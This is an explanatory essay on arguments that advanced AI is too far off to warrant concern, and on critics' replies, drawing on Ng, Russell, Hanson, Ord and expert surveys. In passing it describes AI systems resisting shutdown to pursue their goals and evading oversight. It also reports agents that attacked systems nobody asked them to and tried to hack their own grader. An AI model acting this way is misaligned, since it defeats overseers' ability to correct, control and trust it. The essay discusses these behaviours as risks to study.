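# Arguments that advanced AI is too far off to warrant present concern, and how critics answer them

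## The three objections and who has made them

For more than a decade, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and journalists have disagreed about whether the dangers of advanced AI deserve attention now. Those who are worried think that machines more capable than people could arrive within years or decades and could escape human control, and that work to prevent this should already be under way. Their opponents repeatedly raise three objections: such machines are too far off to worry about, the people who warn of them stand to gain from the warnings, and nobody could stop the technology anyway.

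Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work, but definitions differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose measuring this with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects these and other definitions, partly on the grounds that human thinking is less general than they assume. Two forecasters who agree about the pace of research can still predict different years for AGI if one means AI that matches a well-educated adult and the other means AI that can do every task that any human can do.

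Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Official American documents from late 2026 may therefore use the term for ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts mail.

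An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned.

Most researchers who expect danger worry about a machine pursuing an incomplete objective, not one that hates people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short version of their reasoning in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective engineers give an AI system will leave something out, and a very capable system may damage whatever is left out. Such a system also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the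 evidence by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them in harmful ways. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

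### The objections as arguments

Each objection consists of claims about the world and an inference from them that nobody needs to worry. A critic can dispute either part, and each calls for different evidence. In the lists below, "fact" marks a claim about the world, which may be false, and "inference" marks the reasoning.

The distance objection:

1. AGI will not arrive for many decades, and perhaps not for centuries. (Fact)
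2. The dangers at issue will not arise before AGI does. (Fact)
3. If a danger is that far off, people lose nothing important by leaving it until later. (Inference)
4. Therefore the dangers of advanced AI need no attention now.

The motive objection:

1. The people who warn about advanced AI gain from doing so, in money, market position or attention. (Fact)
2. If people gain from a warning, their warning deserves no weight. (Inference)
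3. Therefore these warnings give nobody a reason for concern.

This conclusion removes only one reason for concern. To show that concern itself is misplaced, an objector must also establish that the case for danger rests only on the word of people with a stake in the matter.

The inevitability objection:

1. Companies and states compete so hard over AI that nobody can halt its development. (Fact)
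2. Short of a halt, nothing that people do now would much reduce the danger. (Fact)
3. If people cannot change an outcome, concern about it is pointless. (Inference)
4. Therefore concern about advanced AI is pointless.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is easy to overlook. Cities in earthquake zones have building codes even though nobody can stop earthquakes.

The inevitability objection also differs from the distance objection in that a person can make it while accepting that AGI is near and may kill everyone. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a passage in which Russell distinguishes denial of the problem from what he calls deflection, which means granting that the problem is real but arguing that people should not try to solve it. One of his examples is the reply that the problem is unsolvable, which closely resembles the inevitability objection.

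### Impossible, distant and harmless

People who say there is nothing to worry about may believe that AGI is impossible, that it is distant, or that it will come fairly soon and do no great harm. These beliefs are easy to conflate. AI100, a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, conflated the first two in its report on life in 2030, which said there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." Russell quotes this sentence and complains that the report offers no argument for impossibility. He asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

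The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have both defended the claim of harmlessness. Pinker has argued that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind present-day AI, has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell answers that nobody has to build it in, because staying switched on helps with almost any objective.

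Rapid progress counts against someone who thinks AGI is centuries away, but not against LeCun's argument, which concerns the drives that machines would have whenever they arrive. Similarly, showing that AGI is possible in principle would not answer someone who thinks it is merely a long way off. The distance objection claims only that AGI is far off, so someone who makes it can consistently believe that AGI would be extremely dangerous on arrival.

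### The dispute from 2015 to 2026

The best-known version of the distance objection comes from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Some AI might turn evil hundreds or thousands of years from now, he said, but he did not know how to work productively on anything so far away. He thought the effect of AI on jobs was a bigger worry. These remarks contain both parts of the objection, the claim that the
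danger is remote and the inference that it can therefore be left alone. But Ng did not push the second part very far. Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) reports that when Ng repeated the comparison at a conference the next spring, he added that he did not object to other people forming committees to study the question, but did not want to sit on one himself.

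Worried researchers soon began to collect the growing number of replies. In August 2015 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently led a non-profit that studies AI risk, started a list, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015). Most entries name a critic and label the critic's alleged mistake. Of Muehlhauser's own nine replies, six are labelled "timelines", including those to Ng, LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. Another frequent label is "malevolence confusion", for critics who suppose that the worry is about evil machines. No label corresponds to the motive or inevitability objections, which suggests that the early dispute was largely about dates and the nature of the danger.

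Russell's 2019 article, drawn from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, deals with what he calls forms of denial. He separately addresses the claims that advanced AI is impossible, far off or harmless. He replies to Ng that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He also answers the charge that worried people are ignorant of the technology or hostile to it, pointing out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, founding figures in computing and AI, had raised concerns too.

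Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections into six families. "Too Far" comes first among the objections about priorities, while "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" are separate entries among the technical objections. A longer survey of the same title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the danger outright, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Both surveys are useful catalogues of the objections but less useful for judging their strength, because Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy belong to the worried side and treat the objections as errors to diagnose. The 2023 survey, for example, files the distance objection under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion".

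In 2023 the motive objection became the most prominent of the three. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of experts signed it. Ng responded on Twitter that he did not see the risk, as Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. By October he was accusing large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the public argument that followed. Elon Musk replied that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars and not in "some startup in a garage". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that year to speak about the dangers, also argued against Ng.

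The two camps met in December at a US Senate forum. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado among the participants, as well as Russell, Yoshua Bengio and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* is the fullest early text of the motive objection. Ng allowed that some of those who spread the fears are sincere, but he listed incentives to exaggerate: large companies would like licensing rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits need frightening causes to raise funds, and individuals gain visibility and speakers' fees.

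In the same statement, Ng also estimated the risk, and unlike his Mars argument, the estimate does not depend on AGI being hundreds of years away. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems then fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration and conceded that its assumptions were debatable. The multiplication also works only if each later figure already takes the earlier steps as given, and a system able to choose and pursue such a goal might well be better than average at avoiding detection. Over eight years, Ng had moved from arguing that advanced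 AI is distant to a position much closer to arguing that it is harmless, alongside the objection about motive.

The dispute returned much more loudly in September 2026, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball recounts the episode in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told Bloomberg TV the warnings were more science fiction than science and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation.

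### Who holds which objection

The distance objection has come mainly from people who build AI systems. Ng presented it as the view of "those of us shipping AI technology", in contrast to outsiders such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. It appeals to builders because they see up close how often current systems fail.

The motive objection comes from two groups with little else in common. The first is technologists and executives who fear heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of those predicting catastrophe that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong (2026) reports the remark in an article of the same title and notes that Nvidia's chips power much of the AI industry. The second group is critics of the technology companies, many of them on the left. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues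 that insiders who talk of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and its claim on investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the talk draws attention from data centres and AI in warfare. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks it hides the collapse of the agencies that ought to be regulating business. Huang wants lawmakers to hold off from new rules for AI, whereas Bode wants regulators who function.

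In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a reply to the objection, Alexander (2026) distinguishes three versions of the accusation against companies: that they warn about AI to make their products sound powerful, that they warn to distract from present harms, and that they seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms instead of the public.

Pure examples of the inevitability objection are harder to find, but its first premise, that competition drives development, is common among politicians who describe AI as a contest between countries. Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and that he would keep the United States ahead of China. That does not amount to saying concern is pointless, and Trump himself said of super intelligence in early December that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

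Many sceptics accept one objection and reject the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), writes that machines are not superintelligent yet, though they presumably will be eventually, and that he does not expect them to try to take over the world anytime soon. But he thinks there is good reason to believe that people at some of the leading companies sincerely hold the fears they express. He objects to the effect of their warnings, which have made those companies richer. Ball accuses the industry of dictating the terms of the debate and of selling the public the story that technical advance is inevitable. Huang says that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which implies that somebody can choose the speed.

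Some of these objections are hard to combine. The claim that companies issue warnings to bring in rules that hold back their competitors assumes that rules can do so, which is in tension with the claim that nothing can restrain AI development. The two are not strictly contradictory, since a licensing law might crush small firms in one country and do nothing to stop a rival state. But a person who asserts both must mean something much weaker by "cannot be halted" than "cannot be slowed".

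## Whether a distant problem can be left for later

Even if Ng was right in 2015 that AGI is a long way off, the distance objection still rests on the assumption that people lose nothing important by leaving the problem until later. Whether that is true depends on how long preparation takes and how sure anyone can be of the date. It also depends on whether early work is useful, which is harder to answer.

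### Ng's argument and Russell's replies

Ng's Mars remark, which people tend to quote as a joke about dates, came at the end of a longer argument in an interview with Splinter. Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of the day, and he cited machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese systems had processed nearly all the existing parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in some very different way.

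Ng imagined a crowded Mars colony, centuries from now, where people are dying of pollution, and somebody asking how he could not care about them. He answered that it is "just not productive to work on that right now." He did not deny that such a problem might arise. Higginbotham reports that in 2016 Ng admitted robots might eventually be intelligent enough to worry about.

Ng gave two reasons for leaving the problem alone: it is far off, and nobody knows enough about it to make progress. In a 2015 forum discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter separated Ng's views on timing from his complaint that he could see no fruitful open problem. A problem can be distant but still understood well enough to work on. Engineers who bury nuclear waste can plan thousands of years ahead because they know how the waste will behave.

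Russell answers the first reason with the example of an asteroid. Suppose that astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Russell writes that governments would begin an emergency project at once, and nobody would propose waiting until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long a defence would take.

The asteroid example favours Russell, though, because astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and when, and engineers would know that they had to deflect or destroy it. Researchers worried about AGI in 2015 did not know whether it was coming, when it would arrive, or what they would have to do about it. The example therefore refutes the claim that a problem can wait simply because it is fifty years away, but it does not refute Ng's second reason.

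Russell also amends the Mars analogy. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and states already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Replacing overcrowding with a lack of air changes the kind of problem as well as its urgency. Settlers can deal with overcrowding as it grows over generations, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day, so someone has to solve that problem before the ship leaves. By choosing air, Russell assumes that the dangers of AGI must also be solved in advance, which is one of the points in dispute. Ng could also reply that the ship's builders will think about air in the ordinary course of their work.

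### When preparation comes too late

Russell's point about timing can take a more exact form. Let *T* be the number of years until AGI arrives, and *d* the number of years people wait before they begin serious work. Let *L* be the lead time, the number of years that this work needs to produce adequate safeguards. The safeguards are ready in year *d* + *L*, so preparation fails if

*T* < *d* + *L*.

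Someone who is certain that AGI is at least 100 years away, and that the lead time is 15 years, can wait 85 years without risk. Ng's inference is sound for that person, but it requires a very high degree of certainty, which Ng never claimed to have. He said "maybe hundreds of years", "maybe thousands", and "I don't know". By February 2026 he was putting AGI decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, and that estimate leaves much less time to wait.

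The lead time may also be longer than the technical work alone would suggest. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), points out that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. Even if the technical part of alignment proved easy, *L* would have to include the time needed to establish them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before year 10, a 15% chance in years 10 to 20, a 25% chance in years 20 to 40, and a 50% chance of arriving after year 40 or never. The chance is spread evenly within each band, and the lead time is 15 years.

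If work starts now, the safeguards are ready in year 15. The chance that AGI arrives first is all of the first band plus half of the second, or 10% + 7.5% = 17.5%. If work starts in ten years, the safeguards are ready in year 25, and the chance rises to the first two bands plus a quarter of the third, or 10% + 15% + 6.25% = 31.25%. Waiting therefore adds 13.75 percentage points to the chance of failure.

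All of that difference comes from cases where AGI arrives between years 15 and 25. If it arrives before year 15, even an immediate start is too late, and if it arrives after year 25, starting ten years from now is early enough. A person deciding whether to wait ten years therefore needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive between years 15 and 25. Neither the most likely arrival date nor the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived gives that probability.

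Whether the 13.75 points are worth buying depends on the price. Let *q* be the amount by which adequate safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe once AGI arrives, *H* the harm that the catastrophe would do, and *C* the extra cost of starting now instead of in ten years. Starting now is worth it if

0.1375 × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion but fall far short of human extinction. An early start is then worth up to $13.75 billion. If the safeguards would lower the chance by only one in a million, an early start is worth up to $1.375 million, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two. So a sceptic can accept the lead-time condition and still think present spending is too high, because they think *q* is very small.

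The model is crude in that it treats safeguards as all or nothing, when half-finished ones would probably do some good. It also assumes that people who decide to wait ten years will stick to that plan, though in practice they could watch for signs that AGI is near and start sooner. But they would finish in time only if the signs came at least 15 years ahead, the full lead time in the example.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), doubts that anyone will get such a sign. He thinks the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events are upon us, when only blunt and hasty responses remain. He compares ministers who pick whichever date suits them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts tell the mayor that the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and the mayor carries on as before, reasoning that the experts also think it credible that the volcano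 will stay quiet.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts this logic but disputes its probabilities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he granted that people would have to work early if AGI might appear all at once, at a time nobody could predict. If it had the same 1-in-200 chance of arriving every year, the average wait would be two centuries, but Hanson called even that annual chance "pretty high" and said somebody had better do something. At that rate, with a lead time of 15 years, a ten-year delay adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of failure.

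But Hanson expects AI to advance by many small steps, as most technologies have. In that case the two centuries might be 10% shorter or longer, and nobody needs to start for well over a hundred years. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is on average 200 years away and still disagree about whether to start work now.

### Whether early work is any use

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on programs that learn from rewards, disputes the assumption made so far that a year of work is as useful now as it would be later. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he said that proposing specific mechanisms against the dangers of AGI was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars." An engineer designing an airbag has to know how fast the car goes and what the driver's head will hit. Littman did not mind people raising awareness or sketching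 out the possibilities, but he thought it futile to study AGI safety seriously without understanding AGI.

Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) describes AGI as far off both in years and in the technical and conceptual work remaining. The missing concepts make early safety research harder, because researchers would be designing safeguards for a machine based on ideas nobody has had yet.

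Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published many papers on AI safety. This is a poor reply because it shows only that people can write papers about airbags before there are cars, and Littman's argument does not depend on denying that.

Hanson makes a similar argument and adds an economic one. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he writes that people have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it works. He adds that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will buy far more analysis later, when there is something to analyse. In the 2019 interview, he asked his listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they could have done nothing useful, and that founding an academic field would not have helped. In his view, a field is worth building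 only shortly before people need it.

Hanson sees another drawback to early alarm. If the public hears warnings for decades about a danger that does not appear, it may learn to ignore them by the time the danger is real.

The medieval comparison is not very close. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which answers a version of it set in the year 1500, concedes that present knowledge of how to control AI is very inadequate, but denies that the two situations match. One difference is that nobody in 1500 was trying to build a nuclear weapon, so there was no unfinished one to study.

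Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who believes that the danger is close, offers some support for the value of waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause in AI development some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He says that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so trying to solve their alignment problems felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds the models of 2026 an almost endless source of insight, and thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

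Amodei thinks a year of study is worth much more once there are capable models to study, and this is enough to change the calculation. But his remark is about a pause, and it does not imply that all earlier alignment research was wasted. Anthropic was doing such research throughout.

Return to the example, and suppose that the first ten years of work count for nothing. A person who starts now reaches year 10 with all 15 years of the task still to do, and finishes in year 25. The chance that AGI comes first is 31.25%, exactly what it would have been after ten years of idleness. The gain has vanished and the money is gone. If some of the early work counts, some of the gain survives:

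| Share of the first ten years' work that counts | Safeguards ready | Chance that AGI comes first | Gain over waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Year 15 | 17.5% | 13.75 points |
| Half | Year 20 | 25% | 6.25 points |
| A tenth | Year 24 | 30% | 1.25 points |
| None | Year 25 | 31.25% | 0 |

If early work is useless, as in the bottom row, the chance of being unprepared stays at its highest level in the table. Littman's argument gives people a reason to wait before designing airbags, but it doesn't show that the road will be safe. If useful work can begin only when the machines are nearly dangerous, people will need more time at that point, which is why Amodei now wants companies to slow down.

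### Which early work keeps its value

Littman objects to specific mechanisms, but people can prepare in other ways. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord tried to work out which tasks people should do early and which they should leave for later.

Ord concedes a great deal to the case for waiting. He writes that people are "nearsighted" about time, so the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. That corresponds to the third row of the example's table, where an early start gains very little.

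Other work is worth more the sooner it happens. Finding out early that a whole community is heading in the wrong direction saves years of wasted effort. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruitment compounds, and Ord guessed that one hour spent on it at the start could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought such work might be worth ten times as much early on. He also noted that some research has to be done in stages, so people hired at the last minute cannot finish it quickly. He was least sure of this last point, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

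These effects can preserve the benefit of starting early even if Littman is entirely right about airbags. Suppose that the first ten years produce no safeguards but do produce trained people and working institutions, which halve the remaining lead time from 15 years to 7.5. The safeguards are then ready after 17.5 years, and the chance that AGI comes first is 21.25%, ten percentage points lower than if everyone had waited. The halving is an assumption, and Hanson would say that a field founded too early would not shorten the lead time like this.

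Starting early has helped in at least one field, AI governance. Ord recalls in his 2026 essay that when he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their help. If Dafoe and others had waited until governments asked, far fewer people would have been able to help.

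However, recruits and institutions are little use if AGI arrives before they are ready. Owen Cotton-Barratt based a reply to Ord on this point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If AGI comes early, only people working today will have had the chance to work on safety, whereas many more will have had it if AGI comes late. Extra work usually achieves more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one, so Cotton-Barratt argued for doing more direct research now, on the assumption that AGI comes soon.

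Cotton-Barratt built a small model of this, comparing a unit of work aimed at AGI within 20 years with a unit aimed at AGI 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of the early work is the product of three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late, how well people can aim present work at the early problem compared with the late one, and how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, supplied guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work on the early problem is about three times as valuable, even though early arrival is only about a fifth as likely.

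A second model included the effect Ord had stressed, that work attracts more work. This reversed the result, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two.

These figures are unreliable. They come from at most eight people at one institute, and their guesses differ so much that the first model's answer could be anything from about 0.1, using the lowest guess for each ratio, to about 150, using the highest. But the model does show why preparing for early arrival can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Cotton-Barratt also noted that people might neglect such work anyway, because someone who devotes twenty years to a 1% chance will look rather silly at the end 99 times out of 100.

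The chance that advanced AI arrives early also reduces the value of slow projects less than one might expect. In 2026 Ord estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and put the chance of AI transforming the world within that time at about 1 in 5. On these estimates, a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Hanson suggests that people save their money, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that philanthropists should probably spend more now. Waiting also does not always leave people with more to spend. The FTX Foundation, which the paper names as one of the funders with a crucial role, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it.

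The record of early alignment research is mixed, roughly as Ord's argument would suggest. One programme that carried over badly was that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Muehlhauser used to run. In a conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser compared the institute's approach to writing autopilot software. Engineers of such software choose a design whose behaviour they can guarantee, even if another design would solve the problem with less effort. He also said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge", meaning a clumsy assembly that happens to work.

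He was right about the route. The leading models of 2026 are very large neural networks that learn from data, and their makers can't offer such guarantees. Research on how to build a different kind of machine safely has had little to apply to.

Research on learning from human preferences did much better. In 2017 a group at OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, and it helped turn them into ChatGPT in 2022. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite improvements to such methods as alignment work that people can do before larger models exist. Littman could fairly answer that the group was already working with neural networks and rewards, which engineers later used to build those language models. It is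 also unclear whether the method will work for systems whose output people can no longer judge.

Some early work identified a problem without solving it. In 2024 Bengio could already point to research on reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with whatever measures its success. According to Amodei, in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Researchers had scoped out the possibility of this failure in advance, which is the sort of early work Littman thought was fine, but their work did not stop the agents.

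### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Some critics think the whole case for early preparation is a form of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because they stand to gain or lose an infinite amount. Most philosophers suspect that this argument is flawed. The same reasoning would let anyone who can invent a large enough threat dictate how everybody else should live. The cost condition above looks open to the same abuse, since a large enough harm *H* can offset almost any reduction in the probability *q*.

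Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny and the losses need not be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly". Householders insure against fires with much lower probabilities than these, and people don't regard that as Pascal's mistake.

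The strength of this reply depends on its estimates. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and adequate safeguards would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points once AGI arrives, then starting now instead of in ten years saves an average of 55 million lives in the example. Replacing the 5 percentage points with the 1 in 10 million that Ng offered the Senate reduces that average to 110 lives.

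Even 110 lives is about as many as are lost when a medium-sized airliner crashes, and governments spend a good deal to prevent that. But it would justify only a modest programme, certainly not a reorganisation of the AI industry. An estimate as small as Ng's is also hard to trust, because the chance that a person has made a mistake in reasoning about an unfamiliar technology is surely greater than 1 in 10 million.

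The comparison with Pascal is stronger against people who count everyone who might ever live among the losses. For them, the harm is so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it can seem to outweigh every present concern. Bengio, for example, is worried about advanced AI but does not reason this way.

It also has some force for an individual deciding what to do. A single researcher may change the odds by less than one in a million, even if the danger is 10%. But the same is true of a single safety inspector, and people don't conclude from this that a country should have no inspectors.

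Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on how large the probability is, and some of the people closest to the technology decline to estimate it. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, told Fortune that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. "Not zero" could mean 1 in 10 million or 1 in 4, which would justify very different budgets.

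## What surveys and forecasts say about when

The distance objection also depends on its first premise, that AGI will not arrive for many decades. Nobody can check an arrival date in advance, so the two sides have argued about what experts expect and how well experts predict AI.

### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers whom the association has honoured for their work. He gave them the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Etzioni was responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had cited surveys of experts on when machines would reach human level.

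According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable, so he took the last two groups, 92.5% of the total, as evidence that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni's poll had not asked about a threat. They said Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the experts he cited gave too little weight to late dates. Russell and Bostrom could both expect superintelligence to be decades away and still want people to prepare for it. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate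 change.

Etzioni did not address this point in his published response. He apologised for quoting an unnamed Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that claims about risk should rest on data, and said that time would tell.

His own data are weak evidence even about dates. The answer "more than 25 years" covers 2042 as well as 2500. A respondent who expected superintelligence in 2042 and thought safeguards would take 15 years would want work on them to start by 2027. The question was also about superintelligence, which might come well after AGI. But the poll shows that hardly any of these researchers expected superintelligence before 2041, and that a quarter thought it would never arrive.

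### The AI Impacts surveys

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run a much larger series of surveys since 2016. It asks some researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption.

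The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each development a 50% chance of happening. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2018), and the 2023 figures come from a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which compares its results with those from 2022.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
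|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years between the first two rounds. It then moved by 13 years in the 14 months between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 round drew on six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, so the respondents came from a somewhat different population. Still, a change of that size suggests that researchers had seen something unexpected.

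HLMI is harder to reach than AGI as most people define it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" includes physical tasks, and that a machine must do all of them better and more cheaply. An AI system that could do the work of any lawyer, programmer or mathematician but could not install a kitchen would fall short of HLMI. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 should therefore expect AGI sooner, perhaps much sooner.

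The latest round surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, but AI Impacts released the results only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the survey's questions, about when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, has already been answered, which bears on how far to trust the other forecasts.

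### Why the same researchers give different dates

In 2023 the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so if anything the date for occupations should be earlier.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents who got the occupations version first had to consider particular jobs, then think of one that machines would be among the last to take over. After imagining that job, they may well have settled on a later date than people who had only read the words "every task".

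Forecasts also depend, to a smaller extent, on whether the question specifies a probability or a number of years. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which HLMI will have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible. It asks others for the probability that it will be feasible within a given number of years. The second group tends to give later forecasts.

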